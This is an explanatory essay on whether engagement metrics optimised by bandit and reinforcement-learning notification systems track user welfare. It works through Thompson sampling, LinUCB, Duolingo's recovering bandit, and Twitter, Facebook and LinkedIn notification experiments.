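# Do engagement metrics optimised by online learning track user welfare in automated messaging systems?

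## What these systems decide and what it means to track welfare

An automated engagement system is software that automatically decides whether, when, how and with what message to contact each user of an app or website. Shops, food-delivery services, social networks and language courses use these systems to send push notifications, emails, texts or cards inside the app. Marketing staff traditionally made these decisions by hand, using rules for broad groups of customers, such as sending a voucher on Friday to everyone who has not ordered for two weeks. *Agentic Personalisation of Cross-Channel Marketing Experiences* (Abboud, Hanna and colleagues, 2025) describes a commercial system that makes these decisions for each user individually. Its makers had deployed it across 150 million people.

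The software learns from what people do after a message, such as opening it, tapping it, buying something, ignoring it or switching notifications off. Operators call these responses engagement and like to measure them because they come in quickly and cost almost nothing to record. The log does not record whether the message did the user any good. This leaves open whether an algorithm that gets better at producing these responses also gets better at serving users, and whether the link between the two strengthens or weakens as data accumulate.

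### One user's day

Suppose a user, Marta, will move to Lisbon in three months and has put a Portuguese course on her phone. The course's messaging system has to decide whether to contact her. A search engine has a query, and a shop's website has the page the customer is looking at, but a system that starts the contact itself has to guess what the person wants, as Yan points out in *Push Notifications*. Users who get irrelevant notifications may disable them or delete the app, and the operator then loses the channel for good, so waiting has to count as one of the system's possible actions. Meta's *Facebook Notifications AI system* (2025) outlines how one large company handles the choice. Meta's models predict, among other things, how likely a user is to click a notification, to open the app afterwards and to turn push notifications off. The system uses such predictions to decide whether to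 show the notification inside Facebook, then repeats the scoring to decide whether to push it to the phone.

Marta's system sends nothing in the morning. Timing matters a good deal. *LLM-Based Intelligent Notification Composition* (2026) gives the example of a well-written dinner notification that is wasted because it is sent at 6 AM. Marta usually practises after dinner, so the system chooses 8.40 in the evening. She has ignored the last four emails, so it chooses a push notification. The wording must also be chosen. The system that Abboud and colleagues built picks attributes such as tone of voice, greeting and offer separately, then looks up the closest match in a catalogue of messages built from components that marketing staff maintain. Marta gets a warning that her 40-day streak ends at midnight.

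She taps the message at 8.52 and does a lesson. The system stores her circumstances, the action it took and her response, and raises its estimate of how well an evening streak warning works on users like her. If she had swiped the message away, the estimate would have fallen. The system uses the new estimate when it makes the next day's choice.

The record does not show whether Marta would have practised at nine without the message. The *incremental effect* of a message is what it changes compared with not sending it. Nobody can observe this for one person on one evening, because she either got the message or did not. Abboud and colleagues estimate it by comparing the change in a user's activity after a message with the change among similar users who received none. An operator can also measure what the whole system adds by keeping a *holdout group* of randomly chosen users who are excluded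 from the system.

### The learner and its reward

A *policy* is a rule that maps the data a system has about a user to an action, which can be sending nothing. For example, a policy might send a push notification at 8.40 to users who practise after dinner, unless they have already opened the app that day. A policy may also choose between actions at random. *Refined PAC-Bayes Bounds for Offline Bandits* (2025) writes a policy as π(a, x), the probability of taking action a for a user with features x.

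Most of these systems use a learner called a *contextual bandit*. The name comes from slot machines, and each available action is called an *arm*. At every decision the learner uses the user's current features to pick one arm, and it receives the reward of that arm only. It therefore has no data on what Marta would have done with a morning email. This creates a trade-off between staying with the arm that has had the best rewards so far and trying others that might do better. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi, 2012) treats this trade-off as central to the subject. Thompson sampling, a common way of balancing the two, picks each arm with a probability equal to the chance that it is the best one, given the evidence so far.

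A contextual bandit takes decisions one at a time, and its arithmetic has no place for what tonight's push does to Marta's response next week. *Reinforcement learning* (RL) does have one. It means learning a policy for a sequence of decisions in which each action can affect later states and rewards. The quantity to maximise is then a sum over time, which Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, write as

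J(π, R) = (1 − γ) · E[R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …],

where R₀, R₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, E is the average over what may happen under policy π, and γ is a discount between 0 and 1. With one step a day and γ at 0.9, a tap a week from now counts for a little under half a tap today. RL looks further ahead than a bandit, but what it looks ahead to is still more of the same reward.

*When Offline Evaluation Misleads* (Lee, Dash and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical push system at a large online marketplace. The business wants a conversion, such as a purchase or booking, within 30 days. A learner that waited for this outcome would still lack results in mid-month for the messages it sent at the start. So the operator trains it on a *proxy reward*, a quickly observed signal that the learner maximises in place of the outcome that matters. The *long-term outcome* is the slow behavioural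 result that the operator wants, such as a purchase within 30 days or a customer who stays for several months. It is a result for the operator, and its definition does not include user welfare.

*Regret*, finally, is a technical term here and has nothing to do with remorse. It is the learner's total shortfall against the best policy. Over T decisions,

Regret(T) = Σ [r(xₜ, π\*(xₜ)) − r(xₜ, aₜ)],

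where r is the expected reward, aₜ the action that the learner took and π\* the best policy. The unit is whatever r measures. Suppose that the evening push gets 12 taps per hundred sends and the morning email 5, but that the email does Marta more good. A learner that settles on the push adds nothing further to its regret in taps. Measured in welfare, with π\* now the policy that is best for her, its regret goes up every night.

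### Three standards of user welfare

Philosophers use "well-being" for what is ultimately good for a person, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* describes it as how well a life is going for the person living it. Derek Parfit sorted theories of well-being into three families, in a passage quoted (and disputed) in *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being*: hedonistic theories, on which the best life is the happiest; desire theories, on which the best life is the one that best fulfils the person's desires; and objective list theories, on which certain things are good or bad for people whether or not they want them. None of these theories includes a way to measure well-being. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2022), a survey of systems that select content for users, lists both defining well-being and measuring it in a running product among the field's open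 problems. Messaging needs cruder standards that could, at least in principle, be checked for a given user, and three are enough here.

*Considered preference* is what the user would want if they knew the relevant facts and had thought it over. The idea comes from the informed version of the desire theory. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) use a similar idea in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*. They divide a person into an impulsive self and a forward-looking self, and treat the forward-looking self's preferences as the person's actual preferences. Their example is a party guest who empties a bowl of crisps while hoping the host will not refill it.

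*Reported well-being* is how the user says she feels, or how satisfied she says she is with her life. It is closest to hedonism, although a questionnaire answer is not itself a pleasure, and life satisfaction may not be one either.

*Achievement of the user's own goal* is whether she does what she set out to do. T. M. Scanlon counted success in one's rational aims as part of well-being, but denied that this amounted to a theory of well-being. An objective list would also include things like knowledge, whether or not the user cared about them. Using such a list for notifications would mean that the operator decides what is good for its users, whereas under the goal standard the user supplies the item on the list.

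The three can give different results for the same streak warning. In one case, Marta taps the warning and repeats an easy lesson she knows by heart, which keeps her streak alive. When asked at ten o'clock, she says she is pleased, so her reported well-being is slightly up. She has made no progress towards her goal of being able to argue with a Lisbon landlord. When she last thought about it, she had resolved to keep her evenings for her daughter, and would rather have lost the streak. If the same warning instead leads her to a hard lesson on the vocabulary of rental contracts, she gets most of it wrong and reports a worse evening, but she learns something she needs and, on reflection, is glad of the nudge. The proxy records one tap in both cases.

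There is no obvious way to weigh the three standards against each other, and averaging them would hide the cases in dispute. A claim that a message benefits users is therefore incomplete without a stated standard. Engagement falls short of all three, but *So, Tell Me What Users Want, What They Really, Really Want!* (2018) concedes that it is easy to criticise companies for equating engagement with true preferences and much harder to name a good alternative. The paper also rejects the inference that all metrics are therefore equally valid.

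### From the tap to the outcome, from the outcome to welfare

There are two links between Marta's tap and her welfare. The *proxy–outcome link* connects taps to the long-term outcome, and it holds if messages that get more taps also leave more people using the course a month later. The *outcome–welfare link* connects that outcome to welfare, and it holds if people are better off for still using the course.

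The two links need different evidence. An operator can test the proxy–outcome link on its own records if there was random variation in who got which message and it waits long enough to see the outcomes. More of these records won't settle the outcome–welfare link, because they don't measure welfare. Systems of this kind rely on the assumption that behaviour is a useful proxy for what users "want, need or value", in the words of *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026). *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value* (Milli, Belli and Hardt, 2020) gives everyday reasons for doubt: people reply to a post because it angers them, or click on an item to find out what it is. Retention is also ambiguous. Marta may stay because she is learning, or because she can't bear to see her 40-day counter go back to zero.

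A proxy can correlate with an outcome, and that outcome with welfare, without the proxy correlating positively with welfare. If both correlations are 0.6, the correlation between proxy and welfare can lie anywhere from −0.28 to 1. Improving only the proxy's correlation with the outcome does not always help users. A better proxy makes the system more effective at producing the outcome, which benefits users if the outcome is good for them but does more harm than a less accurate proxy would if the outcome is bad for them.

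Both links must also hold when the learner changes the message. A correlation across users at one moment does not establish this, because it only describes who clicks and who stays. In an invented example, half the users of a course are keen and half are lukewarm. With a friendly reminder, 60% of the keen users click and 90% stay, while 10% of the lukewarm users click and 30% stay. With an alarming reminder, 80% of the keen users click and 80% stay, while 30% of the lukewarm users click and 20% stay. Under either message, the group that clicks more also stays more, so an analyst who looked across users would call clicking an excellent sign. But switching from the friendly message to the alarming one raises overall clicks from 35% to 55% and lowers retention from 60% to 50%. A learner rewarded for clicks will choose the alarming message. Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox, where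 a surrogate is a short-term measurement that predicts or replaces a later outcome.

Laidlaw and colleagues define a proxy reward as one that correlates with the true reward in the situations that some *base policy* brings about, such as the operator's old hand-written rules. This definition doesn't guarantee a correlation in the situations that a new policy brings about, and a policy chosen for its high proxy score will tend to bring about situations where that score is high, whether or not the true reward is also high. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) restates the general worry, known as Goodhart's law, that when a proxy measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure.

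The link between engagement and welfare can also disappear over time. Marta tapped the first streak warning out of interest but may tap the tenth out of habit. Users who are fed up turn notifications off, so the data on later messages come from the more tolerant users who remain. Lee and colleagues therefore advise operators to check periodically that a higher value of the proxy still goes with higher welfare.

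### What "track" could mean

A metric may be said to track welfare if it ranks actions in the same order as welfare does. Lee and colleagues screen the proxy–outcome link in this sense by averaging the proxy and the outcome for each message variant and checking whether the two sets of averages rank the variants alike. This is nearly enough for a learner that only has to pick a variant, but the ranking has to include the option of sending nothing. Otherwise, if every variant leaves users worse off than no message would, a proxy can rank the variants perfectly and still lead the system to send a message that it should not have sent.

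Tracking welfare may mean the *same direction of change*, so that whenever a new policy raises the metric, welfare rises or at least does not fall. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov, 2022) gives a strict version, calling a proxy "unhackable" if an increase in its expected return can never decrease the expected true return. Ranking the options correctly for each user does not guarantee this. Suppose that, compared with silence, a message raises Marta's proxy score by 4 points and her welfare by 3, and raises Tom's proxy score by 9 and his welfare by 1. The proxy correctly ranks the message above silence for both users. But if the operator's cap allows only one message, a learner that has been writing to Marta will write to Tom instead, which raises the total proxy score by 5 points and lowers total welfare by 2.

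The most demanding reading is the *same size*, where a gain on the metric means a gain of about the same amount in welfare. An operator needs this when it weighs a benefit to some users against a nuisance to others, and it requires someone to convert taps and welfare to a common unit. If the proxy and welfare, in that unit, never differ by more than some constant c for any action, then a switch that raises the proxy by more than 2c must raise welfare, since the proxy can overrate the new action by at most c and underrate the old one by at most c. With a smaller gain, welfare could still fall. Laidlaw and colleagues think that no such constant exists in many realistic cases, because in some states a proxy can differ from the true reward by an arbitrarily large amount.

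## How a contextual bandit picks the hour and the channel

Suppose Marta's course can reach people who practise after dinner, as she does, by email in the morning or by push notification in the evening, and that they open 10% of the emails and 14% of the pushes. The system starts without these figures and can only estimate them by sending messages. An email gets 0.04 fewer opens on average than a push, so the operator wants the system to stop sending emails soon. But if the system settles on one channel too early, an unlucky run with the push could leave it sending emails permanently.

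### Thompson sampling, message by message

Thompson sampling was proposed in 1933 as a way to allocate patients to treatments in medical trials. It stayed obscure until studies in 2010 and 2011 found that it worked remarkably well in practice (Qu, Namkoong and Zeevi, 2025, *A Broader View of Thompson Sampling*). The version for yes-or-no responses, known as the Beta-Bernoulli model, is simple enough to calculate by hand.

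For each arm the learner keeps a *Beta distribution*, a curve over the open rates the arm might have. Beta(a, b) has its mean at a/(a + b), and the curve gets narrower as a and b grow. As in *Further Optimal Regret Bounds for Thompson Sampling* (2012), both arms start from the *prior* Beta(1, 1), a flat line on which every rate from 0 to 1 is equally plausible. When a message is due, the learner draws one random rate from each arm's curve and sends the message using the arm with the higher draw. That arm's a goes up by one if the user opens the message, and its b goes up by one if she doesn't. The other arm's curve doesn't change.

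After 100 sends of each message, the email has 10 opens and the push has 14, so the email's curve is Beta(11, 91) and the push's is Beta(15, 87). One evening the draws might be 9% for the email and 16% for the push, so the bandit sends the push. If the user opens it, the mean of the push's curve rises from 14.7% to 15.5%; if she ignores it, the mean falls to 14.6%. For the next user the draws might be 13% for the email and 12% for the push, so the bandit sends her an email the next morning. With these curves, the push has the higher draw about 80% of the time.

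The algorithm also handles rewards between 0 and 1. If an operator sets the reward at 0.3 for opening a message and 1 for finishing a lesson, the algorithm can count each open as a success with probability 0.3 and as a failure otherwise. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) gives this as the standard extension.

A *greedy* learner skips the random draws and always sends the message with the higher mean, which can leave it stuck on the worse message. Suppose the first 20 sends of each message bring three email opens and one push open. The means are then 18% for the email and 9% for the push, so the greedy learner sends emails. As it sends more of them, the email's mean drifts down to its true 10%, but the push's mean stays at 9% because the learner no longer sends any pushes. Under Thompson sampling, the push's curve is still wide after so few sends, and more than a third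 of the draws from it exceed 10%. The learner therefore keeps sending some pushes and corrects its low estimate.

Thompson sampling also rarely tries unpromising arms. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (2017) gives an example with three arms, which the algorithm picks with probabilities of about 0.82, 0 and 0.18. The second arm gets no trials because the evidence already makes it very unlikely to be the best. A learner that explored by picking arms at random would keep wasting messages on it.

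### How exploration fades

The table shows how often the push wins the draw in Marta's example if both messages have been sent the same number of times and their open rates are exactly 10% and 14%.

| Sends of each message | Opens of email and push | Draws won by the push |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 50% |
| 100 | 10 and 14 | about 80% |
| 300 | 30 and 42 | about 93% |
| 1,000 | 100 and 140 | about 99.7% |

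After 100 sends on each channel, one message in five is still an email, and after 1,000 it is about one in 330. This decline doesn't have to be programmed, because the curves narrow and overlap less, so the draw for email exceeds the draw for push less often.

The process is slower than the table suggests, because a running Thompson sampler doesn't split its messages evenly. It soon sends mostly pushes, so its estimate for the email improves slowly. After 1,000 pushes with 140 opens and 200 emails with 20, the push wins about 93% of draws. An even split would have reached the same percentage with 600 messages instead of 1,200, though it would have sent 300 emails instead of 200.

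Qu and colleagues give an exact expression for how much a two-armed Thompson sampler sacrifices at each step. Write θ₁ and θ₂ for the two unknown open rates. Someone who knew which was higher would expect E[max(θ₁, θ₂)] opens per message. From their equations it follows that Thompson sampling falls short of this, judged by its own current curves, by

½ · Cov(θ₁ − θ₂, sign(θ₁ − θ₂)).

This covariance is large when the gap between the arms could be wide and it is unclear which arm is better, and it goes to zero once that is clear. In Marta's example, the shortfall is 17 opens per hundred messages before any data, 1.3 after 100 sends of each message, and about 0.01 after 1,000. The formula also shows that the algorithm responds only to how much uncertainty is left. In simulations by Qu and colleagues, a policy that also accounted for how useful the next observation would be had substantially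 lower regret.

*Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* gives an upper bound of order √(KT ln T) on the expected regret of Thompson sampling with K arms and T messages. Sending a hundred times as many messages raises this bound a little more than tenfold, so the average regret per message shrinks towards zero.

Exploration never stops entirely, because a learner has to keep trying every arm forever to be sure of the best long-run average, as Herbert Robbins pointed out in 1952. But Rothschild proved in 1974 that if the operator discounts the future, the best policy eventually settles on one arm, and that this arm is sometimes the wrong one. A company that cares mostly about this quarter's opens can therefore have good reason to stop testing before it knows which message people open more.

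### Adding what the system knows about the user

So far the learner has treated everyone who practises after dinner alike. An operator could make it contextual by keeping a separate pair of curves for every combination of features, but each combination would have too little data. Ten yes-or-no features make 1,024 combinations, and sending each of the two messages 100 times in every combination would take more than 200,000 messages.

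A linear model gets by with less, because users with some features in common share data. *Tailored Behavior-Change Messaging for Physical Activity* (2025) combines one with Thompson sampling. Its formula for the expected reward of arm a at time t is

μ(a, t) = Xₜᵀβ + D(a)ᵀγ,

where Xₜ holds the user's features, β their weights, and D(a)ᵀγ picks out a fixed effect for the arm. The learner draws β and γ at random from their current distribution and chooses the arm with the highest result. In this form, however, the features add the same amount to every arm. They help the learner to separate the effect of a message from the kind of person who got it, but they cannot make a push best for Marta and an email best for Tom. That would take weights that differ from arm to arm.

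LinUCB, another widely used algorithm, has such weights. It comes from *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation* (2010). In its basic version it fits a separate linear model for each arm and chooses the arm with the highest value of

θ̂ₐᵀx + α√(xᵀAₐ⁻¹x).

The first term is the predicted reward for a user with features x, and the second is a bonus for uncertainty. The matrix Aₐ accumulates the features of everyone who has received arm a, so the bonus is large for kinds of users who have rarely received that arm. The operator sets the bonus's weight, α.

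LinUCB explores without random draws. With no features beyond a constant, a message's score after n sends reduces to opens/(n + 1) + α/√(n + 1), where the second term is an exploration bonus. In Marta's example, with α = 1 and 100 sends of each message, the email scores 0.199 and the push 0.238, so LinUCB sends the push. It keeps sending the push as the push's bonus shrinks. After about 190 pushes in a row, the push's score drops below the email's, and LinUCB sends an email. Thompson sampling would have scattered a few dozen emails through the same stretch.

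Context helps a bandit only if users differ in which message suits them. Lee and colleagues, who use LinUCB, built artificial data with five kinds of user and five messages. Each kind responded to its own message 40% of the time and to each of the others 15% of the time. Averaged over all users, the five messages were equally good. A bandit without context barely beat choosing at random, while one with context doubled the number of responses.

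A contextual bandit can look better than a single message sent to everybody even if all users have the same favourite, so its gain may not come from personalisation. If an operator can't tell from its data which single message is best, it may pick a poor one and send it to everybody. The bandit avoids this mistake by spreading its choices over several messages. Lee and colleagues confirmed this effect on data they had constructed so that personalisation could bring no gain.

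### Splitting one message into many small choices

A product team has more than two messages to choose from, and choosing the hour is harder still because something has to trigger each decision. *A Self-Triggered Agentic Push Recommendation System* (2026) describes two common designs. In one, the operator works out in advance how many notifications each user should get and when, so the system can't react to what the user has done since. In the other, the system runs at fixed intervals and decides each time whether to send anything. It misses good moments if the intervals are long and wastes computing power if they are short. The paper proposes a system that decides both whether to send a notification and when to run next.

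The cross-channel system of Abboud and colleagues keeps the number of options down by choosing the timing, frequency, channel and each part of the wording separately. For example, six hours, three channels, five tones, four greetings and eight offers make 2,880 possible messages, and a bandit that treated each one as an arm would need an enormous amount of data. Choosing from the five sets separately leaves only 26 options to estimate.

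For each set of options, the system runs Thompson sampling on the Beta-Bernoulli model. It defines success as a yes-or-no version of the message's estimated incremental effect, instead of counting opens as in Marta's example. Given the user's current state, the system draws a value for every option and picks the highest in each set. Together, these choices might describe a playful evening push with a discount. The catalogue may not contain such a message, so the system chooses the closest match among those the user is eligible for.

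Splitting the decision means the system can overlook combinations. A joke may work well in a push notification and badly in an email. If the learner scores tone separately from channel, its score for jokes is an average over both, and it may keep sending jokes by email because they do so well in push notifications. Matching also adds some noise, because the closest message in the catalogue may differ from the attributes the learner chose. The user then responds to the message they saw, and Abboud and colleagues don't explain how the system divides the credit for that response.

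The system has no record of how new users respond. Marta's flat prior would be a poor start for them, because it puts the average open rate at 50% and a learner would need many messages to correct it for each person. Abboud and colleagues instead set the prior from the behaviour of similar users, a method called *empirical Bayes*. If similar users open the evening push 14% of the time and the morning email 10% of the time, a new user might start with Beta(7, 43) for the push and Beta(5, 45) for the email. The system then makes sensible choices from the first day, as if it had already sent her 50 of each.

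A borrowed prior also makes the system slower to adapt to a user who differs from the others. With these invented numbers, a new user would have to ignore 20 evening pushes in a row before the mean of her push curve fell to the mean of the email curve. With a weaker prior, the system would adapt to her sooner, but it would also react more to chance in everyone else's data.

### Duolingo's templates that wear out

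The Beta-Bernoulli model assumes that each arm has a fixed rate, but a message's open rate often changes. Suppose that after 1,000 sends of each message in Marta's example, users tire of the push and its open rate falls from 14% to 8%. The learner would have to send about 1,900 more pushes before its estimate of the push's open rate fell to the email's, because the accumulated data that reduced exploration also makes the estimate slow to change.

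Duolingo, the language-learning company, chose templates for its daily practice reminders at random from a pre-written pool, according to its *hi its duo the ai behind the meme*. Its engineers analysed about 200 million reminders sent over roughly five weeks and counted a success when the learner completed a lesson. They found that a template was more persuasive when a user had not seen it before, and that this novelty wore off. An ordinary bandit makes this problem worse because it finds the best template and repeats it.

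*A Sleeping, Recovering Bandit Algorithm for Optimizing Recurring Notifications* (Yancey and Settles, 2020) describes the company's solution, the *recovering difference softmax algorithm*. "Sleeping" arms are templates that are sometimes unavailable, such as one that only makes sense on Mondays or for a user who has a wager on her streak. "Recovering" arms are templates that lose some of their appeal after use and regain it while unused.

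Conditional eligibility makes a fair comparison difficult. People with long streaks tend to do their lesson whatever message they get, so a template reserved for them looks excellent. The algorithm therefore scores each template by a relative difference,

sₐ = (m⁺ₐ − m⁻ₐ) / m⁻ₐ,

where m⁺ₐ is the success rate when the system sent template a, and m⁻ₐ the rate when a was eligible but the system sent another one. Suppose that 60% of eligible users do a lesson after a streak template and 58% of the same kind of user do one after other templates. Its score is about 0.03. A general template with rates of 22% and 20% scores 0.10 and ranks higher, although far fewer of the people who get it do a lesson.

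The algorithm then subtracts a penalty for recent use:

s\*ₐ = sₐ − γ · 2^(−d/h),

where d is the number of days since this user last saw the template, γ the size of the penalty immediately after use, and h the time in which it halves. Duolingo took the shape of this curve from its model of how learners forget words. With an invented γ of 0.10 and h of 14 days, the general template drops from 0.10 to zero right after use and is back at 0.05 two weeks later. For a little over eight days it ranks below the streak template, provided that the user hasn't seen that one for a long time.

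Finally, the algorithm turns the eligible templates' scores into probabilities with a *softmax*, which makes each template's probability proportional to exp(s\*ₐ/τ). A smaller τ concentrates the choice more on the best score. With τ at 0.02 and the streak template as the only alternative, the general template has a 19% chance of being chosen on the day after use and a 69% chance after two weeks. Thompson sampling explores less as data accumulates. Here, more data would make the scores more accurate, but it would not make the choice any less random as long as τ stays the same.

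In a live test against what Yancey and Settles call a strong baseline, the algorithm raised daily active users by 0.5% and the retention of new users by 2%. These gains come from choosing better among reminders, so they don't measure how users would have fared with no reminders. They are also small in relative terms, at about five extra daily users per thousand, though that is a lot of people at Duolingo's size.

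*Dynamic Planning and Learning under Recovering Rewards* (Simchi-Levi, Zheng and Zhu, 2021) later treated recovering arms more generally. Its learner can use several arms at a time, each of which loses value when used and regains it while idle. The paper doesn't assume a particular recovery curve, whereas Duolingo's formula fixes the curve's shape in advance.

Duolingo has published little to show whether it still uses the 2020 algorithm. In July 2026 Duolingo Research still offered the notification data from that paper, in which a success means a lesson within two hours of the reminder. The algorithm chose the reminder's wording, while a much simpler rule has since reportedly set the hour. In a December 2024 podcast interview quoted in Lenny Distilled's *Jackson Shuttleworth*, the head of the company's retention team said that the practice reminder goes out 23 and a half hours after the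 user practised the day before. This rule follows each user's habits without estimating anything. Someone who did a lesson at 8.40 last night gets the reminder at 8.10 tonight.

More recent changes concerned when not to send a notification. On her personal website, Cailyn Hansen, who led Duolingo's notifications engineering team until late 2025, describes two experiments. One delayed non-urgent notifications that would have arrived within 30 minutes of another. The other dropped certain notifications to users who had already extended their streak that day, which cut the volume by more than 11 million a day. Hansen reports that both raised the number of daily active users, the second by a record amount for a single experiment, but she gives no figures and the company has not published the tests. If her account is right, Duolingo had been sending messages that reduced daily active users, the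 company's own measure. It could not have learned this from a bandit that only chooses which template to send, because sending nothing was not one of the bandit's arms.

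## How reinforcement learning plans messages over days

A bandit rewarded for opened notifications will never choose to send nothing, even when it has that option. O'Brien, Wu and colleagues (2022) explain why in *Should I send this notification?*, using push notifications at Twitter. A notification that is sent has some chance of being opened and one that is held back has none, so a learner that looks one step ahead always sends, however weak the message. It counts the immediate open but misses the later damage, when the user switches notifications off, gets used to ignoring them or deletes the app.

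Companies used to contain this with rules of thumb. Twitter capped the number of notifications per user per day and held back those with a low predicted open rate. LinkedIn predicted how much a notification would raise the chance of a visit soon afterwards, and sent it if the relative increase exceeded a threshold (Yuan, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2022, *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Mobile Notifications*). With a threshold of zero, the system would have sent every notification with a positive short-term effect, which Yuan and colleagues expected to annoy users and hurt engagement in the long run. Engineers had to find a better threshold by testing values on live users, typically for one to three weeks.

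### The value of waiting

Reinforcement learning includes the later damage in the calculation. The *state*, s, is the information the system has at each decision. For Marta, it might include the number of notifications she got in the past 24 hours, the time since her last visit and the number of visits she made in the past week. The *action*, a, is to send or to wait. The *reward*, r, is the score the system receives before the next decision, such as one point for a visit. As before, γ is the discount factor.

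The learner estimates Q(s, a), the total discounted reward to expect from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible from then on. The *Bellman equation* splits this total in two:

Q(s, a) = E[r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)].

Here s′ is the state at the next decision, and the maximum runs over the actions a′ available then. The value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the state it leads to. The system sends a message if Q(s, send) is greater than Q(s, wait).

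Suppose that Marta's course has one message ready for her every evening. Half the time it is a strong one, which she would open with a probability of 20%, and otherwise a weak one, which she would open with a probability of 2%. Either message carries a 1% risk that she turns notifications off for good. Let V be the value of still being able to reach her the next evening, and p the chance that she opens tonight's message. Sending is then worth p + 0.99γV and waiting is worth γV, so sending is better only if

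p > 0.01 · γ · V.

With γ at 0, the right-hand side is zero and the system sends everything. With γ at 0.9, V is about one open and the right-hand side is 0.9%, so the system still sends everything. With γ at 0.99, V is about 6.7 opens and the right-hand side is 6.6%, so the system sends only the strong messages. It can then reach Marta for 200 evenings on average and gets 20 opens, compared with 100 evenings and 11 opens if it sent something every evening.

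Giving more weight to future rewards does not always make a learner send fewer messages, though. *Learning with Abandonment* (Johari and Schmit, 2018) studies a platform whose users leave permanently once it exceeds a limit it cannot observe. Suppose the platform's reward is proportional to the number of messages it sends a week, and users' limits are spread evenly between zero and ten. If each user's limit never changes, it follows from the paper's result that the platform should send five messages a week from the start, whatever the discount factor, even though half the users leave at once. Anyone who tolerates five messages in the first week will always tolerate five, so giving the future more weight increases the gains and losses from sending more messages in the same proportion.

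If the limits instead change at random every week, every message brings a new risk, so a more patient platform sends fewer. The best number falls from five a week at γ = 0 to 2.4 at γ = 0.9 and 0.9 at γ = 0.99. In both versions the platform protects its own future rewards, and it gives up users when doing so increases its total reward.

### Early systems at Facebook and Twitter

By 2018 Facebook was using Q-learning for some of its push notifications. According to *Horizon* (2018), the reward counted interactions and activity on Facebook, minus a penalty for every notification sent. The system sent a notification if Q(send) exceeded Q(drop) by a large enough margin, and an automatic controller adjusted that margin to keep the system's behaviour close to its predecessor's. Facebook reported a significant improvement in activity but gave no figures. In a plot of the live test, the new policy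 starts level with the old one on the metric it was trained to maximise, then pulls ahead as engineers retrain it daily on the data it has generated.

At Twitter, O'Brien and colleagues instead built a model of how users behave and calculated the best policy for that model. Its state includes the user's *streak*, the number of notifications in a row that she has opened or, as a negative number, ignored. Someone who has opened three in a row is at 3, and if she ignores the next one she drops to −1. In Twitter's logs, people who had just opened several notifications were more likely than usual to open the next one, and people who had ignored several were less likely. A weak message therefore worsens the policy's results even if nobody turns notifications off, because a user who ignores it becomes less likely to open the next one. Anything that makes users more likely to open later notifications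 improves those results.

The logs cannot show how much of this pattern the notifications cause. A user who opens everything at weekends and nothing on weekdays will produce long streaks even if no notification affects whether they open the next. O'Brien and colleagues therefore chose a number, κ, for the share of the pattern they assumed to be causal. If a run of ignored notifications went with a 30% lower open rate, for example, and κ was 0.2, the model would use a 6% reduction. They tried several values in a 33-day live test. The table shows the main results as changes from Twitter's existing rule of thumb.

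| Policy | Change in daily cap | Notifications sent | Open rate | Daily active users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send everything | none | +16.78% | −11.97% | +0.41% |
| Send everything | +2 | +24.95% | −15.52% | +0.50% |
| RL, κ = 0.2 | +2 | −5.79% | +7.96% | +0.20% |
| RL, κ = 0.4 | none | −13.08% | +14.48% | −0.34% |
| RL, κ = 0.6 | +1 | −12.65% | +14.72% | −0.22% |

With κ at 0.2, the planner sent fewer notifications than the old rule but had slightly more daily users. The other two RL versions lost daily users. None of the policies had a statistically significant effect on the number of people with notifications enabled.

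Sending everything raised daily users more than any RL version did. It also produced more opens over the 33 days. Multiplying sends by the open rate gives between 2.8% and 5.6% more opens than the old rule, compared with about 1.7% more for the best RL version. The short-sighted policy therefore did better on the quantity that the planner was built to maximise. The damage from sending too much may take longer than 33 days to appear, but this test doesn't show that it ever outweighs the gain. O'Brien and colleagues concede that discounted opens are not the true objective, since a user can open a notification and get nothing out of it.

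### Learning from old logs at LinkedIn

LinkedIn used *offline* reinforcement learning because a half-trained policy experimenting on users might bombard them with messages. In offline learning, the policy trains on a fixed set of logs and goes live only when training is finished. LinkedIn's logs covered one week and a small percentage of users, for whom the system had made some of its decisions at random.

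Yuan and colleagues used this method for notifications that can wait, such as news of a colleague's work anniversary. The reward was a visit to the site before the next decision. They mention disabled notifications as a possible negative reward but did not include them. In a one-week live test, the number of sessions rose by 0.30% while the number of notifications fell by 3.49%. Users also unfollowed notifications 4.37% less often, but most of that drop reflects the lower volume, and the drop per notification was under 1%. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that a week is short and would like to know the effect over a year.

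Offline Q-learning is prone to choosing actions whose value it has overestimated, because it picks the action with the highest estimate and cannot check that estimate by trying the action. Yuan and colleagues trained 128 policies on the same simulated data with different technical settings, and only 38 did better than the policy that had generated the data.

Prabhakar, Yuan and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-objective Optimization of Notifications Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, responded with *conservative Q-learning*, which pushes down the estimated value of actions that the logs do not support. Their reward also combined several objectives:

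r = w₁ · visits + w₂ · predicted clicks − w₃ · notifications sent.

In a live test against LinkedIn's best system without RL, a Q-learner without the conservative correction sent 7.72% more notifications, reduced the click rate by 7.79% and reduced weekly active users by 0.69%. With the correction, sessions rose by 0.24%, weekly active users by 0.18% and the click rate by 2.26%, while notification volume fell by 1.73%. Planning ahead evidently does little good when the value estimates are poor. The weight w₃ also applies the same penalty to every notification, whether the user welcomes it or finds it annoying.

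*Generative Sequential Notification Optimization via Multi-Objective Decision Transformers* (Ocejo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) replaced this learner with a *decision transformer*, which applies the type of neural network behind today's language models to one user's recent history. In training, the network receives each logged state and the rewards that followed, known as the *return-to-go*, and learns to predict the action that the old policy took. In use, the engineers supply a high return-to-go, and the network outputs the action that went with such a return in the logs. The output becomes unreliable if the requested return is far from normal for that user. The network therefore also learns the range of likely returns in each state, and the system sets the return-to-go at around the 70th percentile of that range.

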